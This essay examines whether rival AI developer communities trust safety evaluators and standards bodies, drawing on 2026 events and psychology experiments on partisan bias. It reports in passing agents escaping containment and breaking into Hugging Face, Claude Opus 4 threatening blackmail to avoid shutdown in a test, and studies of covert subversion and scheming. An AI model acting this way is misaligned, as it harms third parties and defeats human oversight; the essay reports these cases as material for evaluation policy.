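# Whether rival AI developer communities accept safety evaluators and standards bodies as neutral

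## The bodies that test AI and the communities that judge them

AI developers test their own models before release, but governments, customers and the public can rarely repeat those tests and so rely on outside organisations. Some test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, some run public leaderboards that companies use to compare their products, and some write standards that describe what a careful developer does. Critics have accused many of them of siding with the companies, with AI safety campaigners or with a national government. Their work does little to settle disputes unless groups that compete with or distrust one another accept it.

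Most of this work consists of evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models. During a test the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and limits. The harness can affect the result, because a model that can search the web and keep notes may finish a task that it would fail without those tools.

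### Four kinds of body

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best known of the nonprofit evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026 two of its employees and an outside researcher reported on an incident at OpenAI the month before. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) had escaped their containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

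Apollo Research, another evaluator, is currently studying for OpenAI whether a model could covertly work against its developer. Under a November 2026 agreement, it will publish one report on what training gave the models an incentive to do and another on whether anybody would detect subversion, according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the evaluators' industry group. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Large consultancies such as Accenture have entered the business too. Even so, Andrew Freedman told NPR he estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license such evaluators.

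Governments have also built their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute began assembling its team in November 2023 and has tested several companies' models before release. In one of its regular tests, a model must use hacking skills to find a "flag" hidden in a computer system, and the result can be scored without a human marker. The institute also asks experts to probe models and their safeguards, and it compares people working with AI to people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Quick automated tests take a few days. If they reveal something worrying, the institute runs slower tests, the most thorough of which can take several weeks. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay from its first year, the institute judged the science too young to certify any system as safe. Evaluators were still expressing similar doubts in 2026, when Alex Mallen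 of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to learn anything from a test about settings outside it. Readers of an evaluation therefore have to trust somebody's judgement about what the results mean.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American models on performance and security.

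Benchmark makers produce tests that many parties can run or cite. Epoch AI, a research institute, built FrontierMath, a collection of very hard original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that require the solver to work out an unstated rule. LMArena ranks models by user votes rather than a fixed answer key. A user types a request, two unnamed models respond, and the user votes for the better response. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include many of the companies it tests, grades chatbots on how often they respond unsafely to hazardous requests.

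Standards bodies produce documents. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Auditors can certify a company against it. The European committees CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to accompany the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission formally endorses such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC decide through committees whose membership and votes are in dispute, while NIST is an agency that drafts guidance and takes public comment. NIST's main product in this field is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces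 New AI Actions* (2024) called the framework widely adopted in the United States and abroad, but NIST is itself part of the US government.

### The turn to outside evaluators in autumn 2026

Neutrality became a pressing question in autumn 2026 because companies and the White House turned to outside evaluators while no federal law required anyone to use them. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents could do far worse than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He asked every leading company to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors, such as METR's, who have access close to an employee's, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. His precedent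 was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed itself at once, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, it has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company picks its own. The federal government's pre-release vetting, under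 an executive order of 2 June, is also voluntary, according to Newsday (2026). By mid-October six METR employees had office space and system access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and the research company Goodfire, on terms that critics thought fell well short of Altman's promise.

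### The communities and what they stand to lose

Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models whose parameters they keep secret. A bad finding can delay a release or send customers to a competitor. The labs also fear that assessors who work inside the company could carry its secrets to rivals, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported. But some alarming results can help a lab. The policy writer Anton Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that a frightening capability is also an impressive one, and that evidence of scheming or planning helps a company that claims to be close to human-level AI. A competitor who reads an evaluation report could therefore suspect the evaluator of either going easy on the lab or advertising for it.

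Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, which anyone may download and run. Nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. If an evaluator finds that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, a closed lab can add a filter and keep selling it. The obvious remedy for an open-weight developer is not to release the model, which threatens its whole way of working. Open-weight developers therefore have reason to ask whether the same rule burdens all developers equally.

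Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. An American agency's findings can give governments and customers grounds to shut these firms out, and the firms have reasons to doubt the agency's neutrality. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the United States as in a race for "global dominance" in AI, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Amodei pairs his call for evaluators with support for restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. American firms and their political allies worry instead that scrutiny will slow them while competitors abroad escape it. Trump had put off signing a policy similar to the June order because he thought it might weaken America's technological lead.

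The AI safety community consists of researchers, donors and campaigners who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It has close links to effective altruism, a philanthropic and social movement that has funded and staffed much of its work. Many evaluators overlap with this community, and Leicht notes that several prominent ones share funders with policy groups that lobby for evaluations. The dispute over METR's ties involves a similar overlap. Alarming results can hurt the community if the company releases the model anyway and nothing happens, because opponents can then say that the evaluators raised a false alarm. Weak evaluations can also hurt it by making a company look respectable. Zvi was pleased with OpenAI's choice of evaluators in November but insisted that the arrangement did not meet Altman's commitment.

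Researchers on present harms and accountability study matters such as discrimination, surveillance, and the effects of AI on workers and children. They often object to the choice of what to test, before there is any finding. The accord's first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems, but not discrimination or child safety. A clean result on bioweapons could even set this group back if it lets a company call its product safe. The group's alliance with the safety community is also wary. In October 2025 Leicht and another commentator, Dean Ball, urged safety advocates to drop their allies in the wider coalition and trade away state AI laws for federal rules on the most advanced models. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that this would vindicate the critics who regard safety people as "conniving and in bed with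 industry".

Opponents of regulation lose when an alarming finding becomes an argument for a law. In a much-cited 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options until they got it. Leicht calls such results a rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that viewers can see as either animal. People who already worried about such behaviour see a model that can blackmail, while others see a model that somebody steered into blackmail. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, took the second view. That July, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming as anecdotal and short of control conditions, and Sacks cited it as proof of a method "designed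 to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Yet people who dislike regulation may still accept evaluators. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord, including its external auditors, as a step towards self-regulation. Two examples are too few to support even a guess, but they fit a pattern in which opponents of regulation object to evaluations as grounds for law.

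Few people or organisations belong to only one of these groups. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, was the victim of OpenAI's agents, and by October was in talks with Anthropic about becoming an outside evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, now leads a safety nonprofit and complains that the companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, criticised the scheming papers much as Sacks did. Employer, politics and nationality can each lead a person to read the same report differently, so it is risky to use any one of them to predict what that person will accept.

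### Independence, impartiality, perceived neutrality and acceptance

People who call an evaluator neutral may mean different things. One is independence, the absence of financial, personal or organisational ties that could influence the body. Outsiders can check this if they can see the body's contracts, its accounts and the careers of its staff. Another is impartiality, the absence of systematic error in favour of any party in the body's findings. Checking this requires repeating the tests or comparing the results with what happens later. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives the evaluator a reason to prefer one result, which makes such error more likely but does not prove it.

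Perceived neutrality is an observer's judgement that the body favours no side, so two observers can honestly disagree about it. A community accepts a body when it acts on the body's results or rules, including those that go against the community. Sacks's use of the British paper is weak evidence that he accepts the institute as a referee, because the paper suited his case.

The AI Security Institute wrote that outside evaluators often gain legitimacy from their independence and so support public confidence. That is plausible as a tendency, but independence does not always bring legitimacy, and legitimacy does not always bring public confidence. In a hypothetical case, two evaluators, Alder and Birch, each test the same closed model and the same open-weight model to see whether they will help with a cyberattack. The closed model actually helps with 10 per cent of requests and the open one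 with 30 per cent.

Alder takes no money from AI companies and employs nobody who has worked for one. It reports 10 and 30. The open-weight developers notice that Alder's previous three reports were also unfavorable to open models, decide that it dislikes openness, and ignore the result, even though Alder is impartial. Birch takes fees from the closed lab, and two of its staff used to work there. It reports 11 and 29 and publishes its prompts and scoring code. The open-weight developers trust Birch even less, but they rerun the test, get nearly the same figures, accept the result, and retrain their model.

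Alder could also lose its impartiality without acquiring any ties, for example by writing its prompts in a format that only the closed model had learned to refuse. The open-weight developers would then be right to object. But an impartial test and a biased one would look the same to them, because either way they would see a fourth bad report from the same evaluator, and in a real case they wouldn't know the true rates.

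## What experiments show about judging a neutral party

The open-weight developers who rejected Alder's fourth bad report could not tell whether the evaluator or their own loyalty was at fault. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly by showing the same film, report or proposal to people on opposite sides and comparing their judgments. The two sides usually disagree, and researchers still argue about why. Most of these studies tested students and members of the public.

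The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, which means people judge evidence by whether they welcome its conclusion. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, has focused on a form of this called identity-protective cognition, in which people protect their standing in a group. Suppose an engineer at an open-weight company reads an unfavourable evaluation of her firm's model. Her private opinion will hardly change what governments do about open models, so being wrong has almost no consequences for her, but she may lose her colleagues' goodwill if she tells them the report is right. In Kahan's account this pressure works unconsciously, so she notices the report's flaws more easily without ever deciding to side with her colleagues.

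### What people notice

On 23 November 1951 Princeton beat Dartmouth in a game of American football. Princeton's star player left the field with a broken nose, a Dartmouth player broke his leg, and each college's student newspaper blamed the other team. *They Saw a Game* (Hastorf and Cantril, 1954) reports that a week after the game 93 per cent of 161 Princeton students called it "rough and dirty" and none called it clean and fair. Among 163 Dartmouth students, only 42 per cent chose "rough and dirty", while 39 per cent wrote in "rough and fair".

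The two psychologists then showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students, who marked every infraction they saw. Dartmouth students counted an average of 4.4 infractions by the Princeton team, and Princeton students counted 4.2. But Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 infractions by the Dartmouth team, while Dartmouth students counted 4.3. A Dartmouth alumnus who watched the film couldn't find the fouls he had heard about, and telegraphed to ask for the part he thought was missing.

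If loyalty shaped these counts, it affected what the viewers noticed in the first place, but the study leaves considerable doubt that it did. The officials had penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which is closer to the Princeton students' picture, so perhaps only the Dartmouth students saw the game inaccurately. Dartmouth students also rated about half of their own team's infractions as flagrant, against a third of Princeton's, which is hard to explain by loyalty. The viewers belonged to two fraternities and two student clubs, which watched the film about a month apart, so other differences between the groups may have affected the counts.

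Later writers have simplified the story. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues open *They Saw a Protest* (2012) by saying that the students found errors in the officials' calls against their own team, but Hastorf and Cantril didn't ask about the officials' calls. Somebody who saw half as many Dartmouth fouls would probably resent a referee who called them all, but that is an inference from the study.

Kahan and his colleagues ran a better test, because they randomly assigned what each viewer was led to believe. About 200 American adults watched the same film of a demonstration. According to Kahan and colleagues, half believed that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic, and half that they were protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from the American military. Kahan explains in the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They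 Saw a Protest"* that participants played jurors in the protesters' lawsuit against the police for breaking up the demonstration. The police replied that the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the way into a building.

The researchers also measured each participant's cultural outlook. They expected egalitarian individualists to find the anti-abortion protesters more disruptive than the anti-military protesters, and hierarchical communitarians to find the reverse. The results supported both predictions, according to a summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE. Kahan and colleagues report that participants also disagreed sharply with people of their own outlook who had heard the other description. The protesters' supposed cause changed the jurors' answers to questions of fact, such as whether the protesters had obstructed anybody.

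Records of AI agents at work are similarly open to interpretation. If an agent probes a server outside its task, one reader might see sabotage and another a clumsy attempt to solve a problem, and the developer's name on the transcript could influence which they see. This is a guess by analogy, though the dispute over Claude's blackmail threats followed much the same pattern.

### How strictly people check a method

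Most readers of an AI evaluation see only a report, so for them loyalty is more likely to affect how hard they look for faults. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. They gave each student two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

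Each student first read a card with only a study's finding, then a card that described and criticised its method. Students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study in favour of deterrence 1.5 and the study against it −1.6. Opponents rated both studies negatively, but gave the study in favour a much lower score (−2.1) than the study against (−0.3).

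The students also reported how much each study had shifted their attitude to the death penalty. Positive numbers in the table mean a shift towards supporting it.

| Stage at which students reported a shift | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding only, study for deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Finding only, study against deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Method and criticisms added, study for deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
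| Method and criticisms added, study against deterrence | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Both groups moved in the direction of the evidence when they saw only a study's finding, but once they could also examine its method, each group moved towards its own side regardless of which study it was reading. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) later examined how this happens. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, produced more rebuttals to them, and judged them weaker as a result.

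Biased readers are hard to identify because the faults they find can be real. A developer who complains that an evaluator wrote poor prompts may be right. Detecting a double standard would require knowing whether the developer read the last favourable report as carefully.

Lord, Ross and Lepper also drew a stronger conclusion, that mixed evidence can push opponents further apart. By the end of the session, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points against it. These figures depend on people's own reports of how much they had changed, and the conclusion has held up poorly. Guess and Coppock (2020) report in an appendix that replications measuring opinions before and after the reading found no such polarisation. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that real polarisation after mixed evidence occurs but is infrequent.

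The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group, because everyone read the same pair of studies. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) addressed this with three large survey experiments that gave different people different evidence at random. In the death penalty experiment, run in 2014, 118 people received the original mixed pair. Supporters again thought the study supporting deterrence was much better conducted (by 3.2 points), and opponents preferred the other (by 2.8). These people also said that the evidence had driven them apart, but unlike the 1979 students, they leaned to their own side as soon as they read the bare findings. It is therefore less certain than the table suggests that the damage happens while people check the method.

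Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave a different result. Among all 686 participants, supporters who read two studies for deterrence ended up 0.68 scale points more favourable to the death penalty than supporters who read two studies against it. For opponents, the difference was 0.23 points in the same direction, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Nearly all of the supporters' movement came from the studies against deterrence. The estimates for opponents were too small to distinguish from zero, so they show no backlash but don't establish persuasion. The results were clearer in the experiment on raising the minimum wage, which had 1,169 participants. Information in favour of a rise moved opponents 0.77 points towards supporting it, and information against it moved supporters 0.48 points away.

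People can therefore call a study bad and still shift their views in response to it. A community's complaints about an evaluator's methods are a poor guide to whether the evaluator's findings have had any effect, at least when the people complaining have no public position to maintain. Company spokesmen do have one, and anonymous surveys cannot show how they would behave.

### Why both sides resent the same report

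The students in the death penalty study took mixed evidence as support for their own views, yet supporters of rival causes often find the same news coverage hostile. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone and two researchers from that study, Ross and Lepper, tried to explain the difference. They showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Lebanon. The coverage dealt largely with how far Israel was responsible. Of the students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral.

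On a nine-point scale, where 5 meant fair and higher numbers meant bias in favour of Israel, the pro-Arab students rated the coverage 6.7 and the pro-Israeli students rated it 2.9. Pro-Arab students recalled 42 per cent of the references to Israel as favourable and 26 per cent as unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16 per cent as favourable and 57 per cent as unfavourable. Each group expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its side.

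This result is known as the hostile media effect, in which opposed partisans each see the same balanced report as biased against them. Vallone and his colleagues proposed two causes and found signs of both. People who think the evidence strongly favours their side will regard an even-handed summary as a distortion, even if they agree with everybody else about what it contains. Partisans may also notice or recall hostile passages more than friendly ones. The two groups still disagreed about fairness after the researchers adjusted for differences in remembered content, so selective memory did not fully explain the effect.

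An AI evaluator could run into both problems with one report. If the evaluator reports "no clear evidence of danger", a safety campaigner who is convinced that the model is dangerous will think this far too soft, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will object that the evaluator tested for it at all. Each may then remember mainly the paragraphs that annoyed them.

Within each partisan group, students who rated themselves better informed saw more bias against their side, with correlations of 0.31 among pro-Israeli and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. This may be reasonable, since people who know more about a subject can think of more that a report left out. Still, the result suggests that a community's best-informed members could be the quickest to see bias against it.

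Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the coverage was balanced. The neutral students rated it 3.8, on the side of bias against Israel, and on every question their average answers were closer to the pro-Israeli group's. The researchers warned against concluding that the pro-Israeli group was right, because Americans who call themselves neutral might lean towards Israel without realising it, and the better-informed neutrals' answers fell about midway between the two groups'. Coverage cannot be biased against both sides overall, so at least one group was wrong, but the other may have been right. Complaints from both sides therefore don't show that an evaluator is neutral.

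Partisans do not always react this way. Three days before the American presidential election of 1980, Vallone and his colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 per cent said that the media had been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89 per cent thought it ran against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of both candidates to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostility. Few of these supporters cared much about the candidates, and they regarded the campaign as over. The effect seems to require commitment to an ongoing dispute, which is common among firms whose products could fail because of a bad evaluation. Vallone and his colleagues suggested that referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators face the same suspicion, but the researchers studied only reactions to the news media.

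### Who counts as an expert, and what an offer is worth

People may also decide whether an author is worth hearing before they look at any method. In 2011 Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked about 1,500 American adults to advise a friend who was reading about climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. Participants had to say whether a book's author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. Each author was fictional, with a doctorate and a post from leading universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers randomly varied whether an excerpt described the risk as high or low. Participants were much more likely to accept an author as an expert when his conclusion matched the common position in their own cultural group.

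Somebody who chooses experts like this can honestly claim to follow expert opinion. If two communities both do so, each will find that most of the people it considers qualified agree with it. Announcing a scientific consensus does not necessarily make the disagreement worse, however. Critics of Kahan's theory point to studies in which messages about the consensus on climate change and other subjects mostly did not drive groups apart.

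People can also judge a proposal by the familiar name attached to it rather than by its content. In Cohen (2003), *Party over policy*, students judged generous and strict welfare proposals after learning which party backed each one. They tended to support whatever their own party supported, with little regard to what was in the proposal. They denied that their party's position had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people.

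Reactive devaluation is the tendency to value an offer less when it comes from the other side. Lee Ross, who worked on both Stanford studies, and his colleagues tested it in the 1980s by asking American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80 per cent of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 2002 Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Ross reported that Israeli Jews liked a real Israeli peace proposal less when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

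Some of this suspicion is sensible, since an opponent who proposes a deal presumably expects to gain from it, and a pedestrian who can't check the details may learn something from the name. But suspicion of the source can't explain everything Ross found. Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa considered two compromise plans, and they thought less of whichever one they believed the university was about to adopt. The university was the source either way, so the plan seems to have lost value simply because it was being offered.

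AI companies now make this kind of offer when they promise outside evaluators access. Critics of OpenAI's November 2026 agreements complained that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Their objection is to the terms themselves and may well be justified. The critics would be showing reactive devaluation if they thought better of identical terms from Anthropic, but we can't tell whether they would from one company's offer.

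### Loyalty or different starting beliefs

People rate otherwise identical information more favourably when it suits their politics. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments on this and found an average correlation of 0.245, with nearly the same figures for American liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). That correlation accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, so it would be a mistake to assume that a critic's group explains what he thinks of a report.

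The pattern is harder to interpret. If an adult steps on a bathroom scale and it reads 30 kilograms, she concludes that the scale is broken. She can do so without wanting to weigh more, because an instrument that contradicts well-founded beliefs is probably wrong. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this objection to research on climate opinion in 2019. A person who sincerely wants an accurate answer, but starts with different beliefs about the climate or about which sources are reliable, can respond to evidence just as a motivated reasoner would.

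Random assignment doesn't separate the effect of what people want from the effect of what they already believe, as Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020. An experimenter can randomly assign the conclusion a participant reads but not the participant's politics, and political groups differ in both their wants and their prior beliefs. Reversing a report's conclusion therefore changes both whether the reader likes it and whether it surprises her, so the experimenter can't tell which change lowered her opinion of the report.

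The objection applies to much of the evidence. A supporter of the death penalty who is confident that it deters murder has some reason to suspect a study that finds the opposite. Someone who believes that nuclear waste is safe will doubt the competence of a scientist who calls it dangerous. Some economists go further and argue that we should often expect even unbiased readers to polarise in experiments like the 1979 one. The protest film study seems less open to the objection, since jurors were reporting what they had seen. But they may have filled in what they couldn't make out with what they knew about protests at abortion clinics.

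This leaves two explanations, each with a different remedy. If the open-weight developers distrust Alder because they expect open models to do well, a better record of past results should eventually change their minds. If they are protecting their standing among colleagues, more results may do little until somebody they respect can accept those results without losing standing. The two causes can also reinforce each other. A developer who hears mostly from colleagues will pick up beliefs that make an unwelcome report surprising as well as annoying. He can later weigh the report fairly against those beliefs and still reach the wrong conclusion.

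In a well-known study published in 2017, Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic asked 1,111 American adults to draw a conclusion from a small table of numbers. One version was about whether a skin cream helped a rash, and another was about whether crime had gone up or down in cities that banned concealed handguns. Participants had to compare proportions instead of raw counts, so the obvious reading was wrong. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version, but on the handgun version their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and his colleagues took this as a sign that skilled people use their ability selectively, checking the arithmetic when the first impression is unwelcome.

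The finding that numerate people were more partisan would be bad news for a field full of mathematically able people, but a 2021 replication did not confirm it. Emil Persson and colleagues preregistered the replication, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Their result removes one of the better reasons for thinking that mathematical skill makes people less fair, though it doesn't show that skill makes them fair.

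### Whether professional judgement helps

Hastorf and Cantril, Lord and his colleagues, Vallone and his colleagues, and Cohen all studied students. The experiments on protest, scientific experts, gun statistics and the minimum wage used members of the public. None of these studies recruited AI developers, evaluators or members of standards committees. They mostly tested attachments to a college, a party, a nation or a moral outlook, which people may hold more deeply than a preference for open models. However, many AI developers have a financial stake in the outcome, which a pedestrian judging Gorbachev's plan did not. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

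The most useful evidence about professionals comes from law. In 2016 Kahan and other colleagues gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem asked whether people who had left reusable water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. The law was the same in both versions of the problem, but in one the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, and in the other they were for a crew building a border fence.

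Members of the public tended to answer according to their cultural outlook, while the judges and lawyers did not. Law students were only slightly less partisan than the public. But when the researchers asked the same judges about the risks of climate change or legal marijuana, they split along cultural lines much as the public did. Something in the judges' training or experience kept their cultural loyalties out of a familiar kind of professional decision, but not out of their judgments on other matters.

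AI researchers are also experts judging within their field, which gives some reason for optimism. They share methods for settling whether a scoring program rejects correct answers or whether a harness gave one model more memory than another, so rival laboratories might well reach the same view on such questions. But few disputes about evaluators are limited to such questions. Whether a 30 per cent rate of help with cyberattacks makes a model unfit for release is more like the question about climate risk than the one about water containers. Answering it requires a forecast, a view of how much danger is tolerable, and a guess about what other developers will do, and AI researchers have no long-settled professional practice for any of these.

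Judges also have precedent to follow, appeals courts to correct them, and rules that keep them out of cases in which they have a stake. The law students' results suggest that learning the subject isn't enough without years of practice under such conditions. AI evaluation is a young field, and many of the people best able to check an evaluator's work are employed by a company that the evaluator tests or by one of that company's competitors.

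## Measuring acceptance and finding the reason for rejection

The classic experiments on bias did not include AI developers, so researchers will have to measure whether developers accept an evaluator. It makes sense to do this before asking why a community rejects a body.

### What communities do

Researchers should list the communities before collecting data. An evaluator looks widely accepted if the list leaves out the people who dislike it, and a hostile critic can nearly always find a lower score by splitting a group in two. For a test of hacking ability, the list would include closed laboratories, open-weight developers, Chinese firms, safety researchers, opponents of regulation, and probably people who defend computer networks.

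The next step is to look at what each community does. Developers can submit models for testing, cite a result that embarrasses them, retrain a model because of it, adopt a standard, or withdraw. These acts usually require some sacrifice, whereas anyone can tell a pollster that they respect independent experts.

METR does fairly well by this test among large American companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read the models' written reasoning. The companies chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a review of Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research.

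Submitting a model for testing is weaker evidence of acceptance than acting on an unwelcome result, because a company may submit one to look responsible. None of the four companies is Chinese, so their cooperation doesn't show whether Chinese developers, who perhaps have the most reason to distrust an American evaluator, would accept one.

It would be better to count the unfavourable results that companies cite and act on, but the records are poor. Companies publish a "system card" with most major models, describing how they tested it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a survey of the field from January 2026, found that these cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms and sometimes don't name them at all. If an evaluator disappears from a company's cards, outsiders would have to ask both of them whether the company dropped it or just stopped naming it.

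Adopting a standard is also ambiguous evidence of acceptance. A company may get certified to ISO/IEC 42001 because a large customer insists on it, while thinking little of the committee that wrote the standard. A company that withdraws from a benchmark may object to the scoring or may be short of staff. For each act, it helps to ask what the community would have lost by doing the opposite.

People can also rely on a result they don't believe. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about the leaderboards that rank language models. Seven recognised that companies can tune their models to do well on a fixed benchmark, yet the researchers went on using leaderboards. All eight preferred the kind that ranks models by users' votes, although one brought up Meta's conduct on such a leaderboard before the release of Llama 4. Counting only visits to the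 leaderboards would have missed this distrust. Eight interviews can show that some people use leaderboards they distrust, but not how common this is.

The figures for each community can be combined by taking their average or by taking the lowest score, and the two methods can rank evaluators differently. Suppose that 80 per cent of closed-lab staff, 80 per cent of safety researchers and 20 per cent of open-weight developers trust one evaluator, while the figures for a second are 60, 55 and 50. The first has the higher average, 60 against 55, but its lowest score is 20, against 50 for the second. In a dispute between closed and open developers, the second would be much more useful, since the first would mostly convince people who were going to believe it anyway.

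The minimum gives a veto to any community willing to tell pollsters it trusts nobody. It is also noisy. With 50 respondents in a community, a true figure of 50 per cent could easily be measured as anywhere between 36 and 64, and the lowest of several noisy figures will tend to be too low. So it seems best to report the average, the minimum and the acts together.

### Surveys of trust

There seems to be no public survey of how much AI researchers trust METR, Apollo, CAISI or the UK institute specifically. Most of the polling is of the American public and concerns independent testing in general.

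The newest poll, from Quinnipiac University in about the start of October 2026, found that 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies comply with independent safety standards and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, according to the news site El Balad's Arabic report, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September found that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported.

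In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89 per cent of 1,690 adults said that independent evaluators should have to review the most powerful systems before release. The survey also asked people to choose between the US government and Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. I suspect that more people would have said they didn't know enough to answer the first question if Verasight had offered that option.

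Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* (April 2026) reports that 71 per cent of respondents trust independent experts to lead the "AI transition", ahead of technology companies (61), federal agencies (51) and elected officials (37). The 71 per cent figure suits Fathom's campaign for licensed evaluators. The 61 per cent for companies is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's result, though the vague wording about leading a transition may explain the gap.

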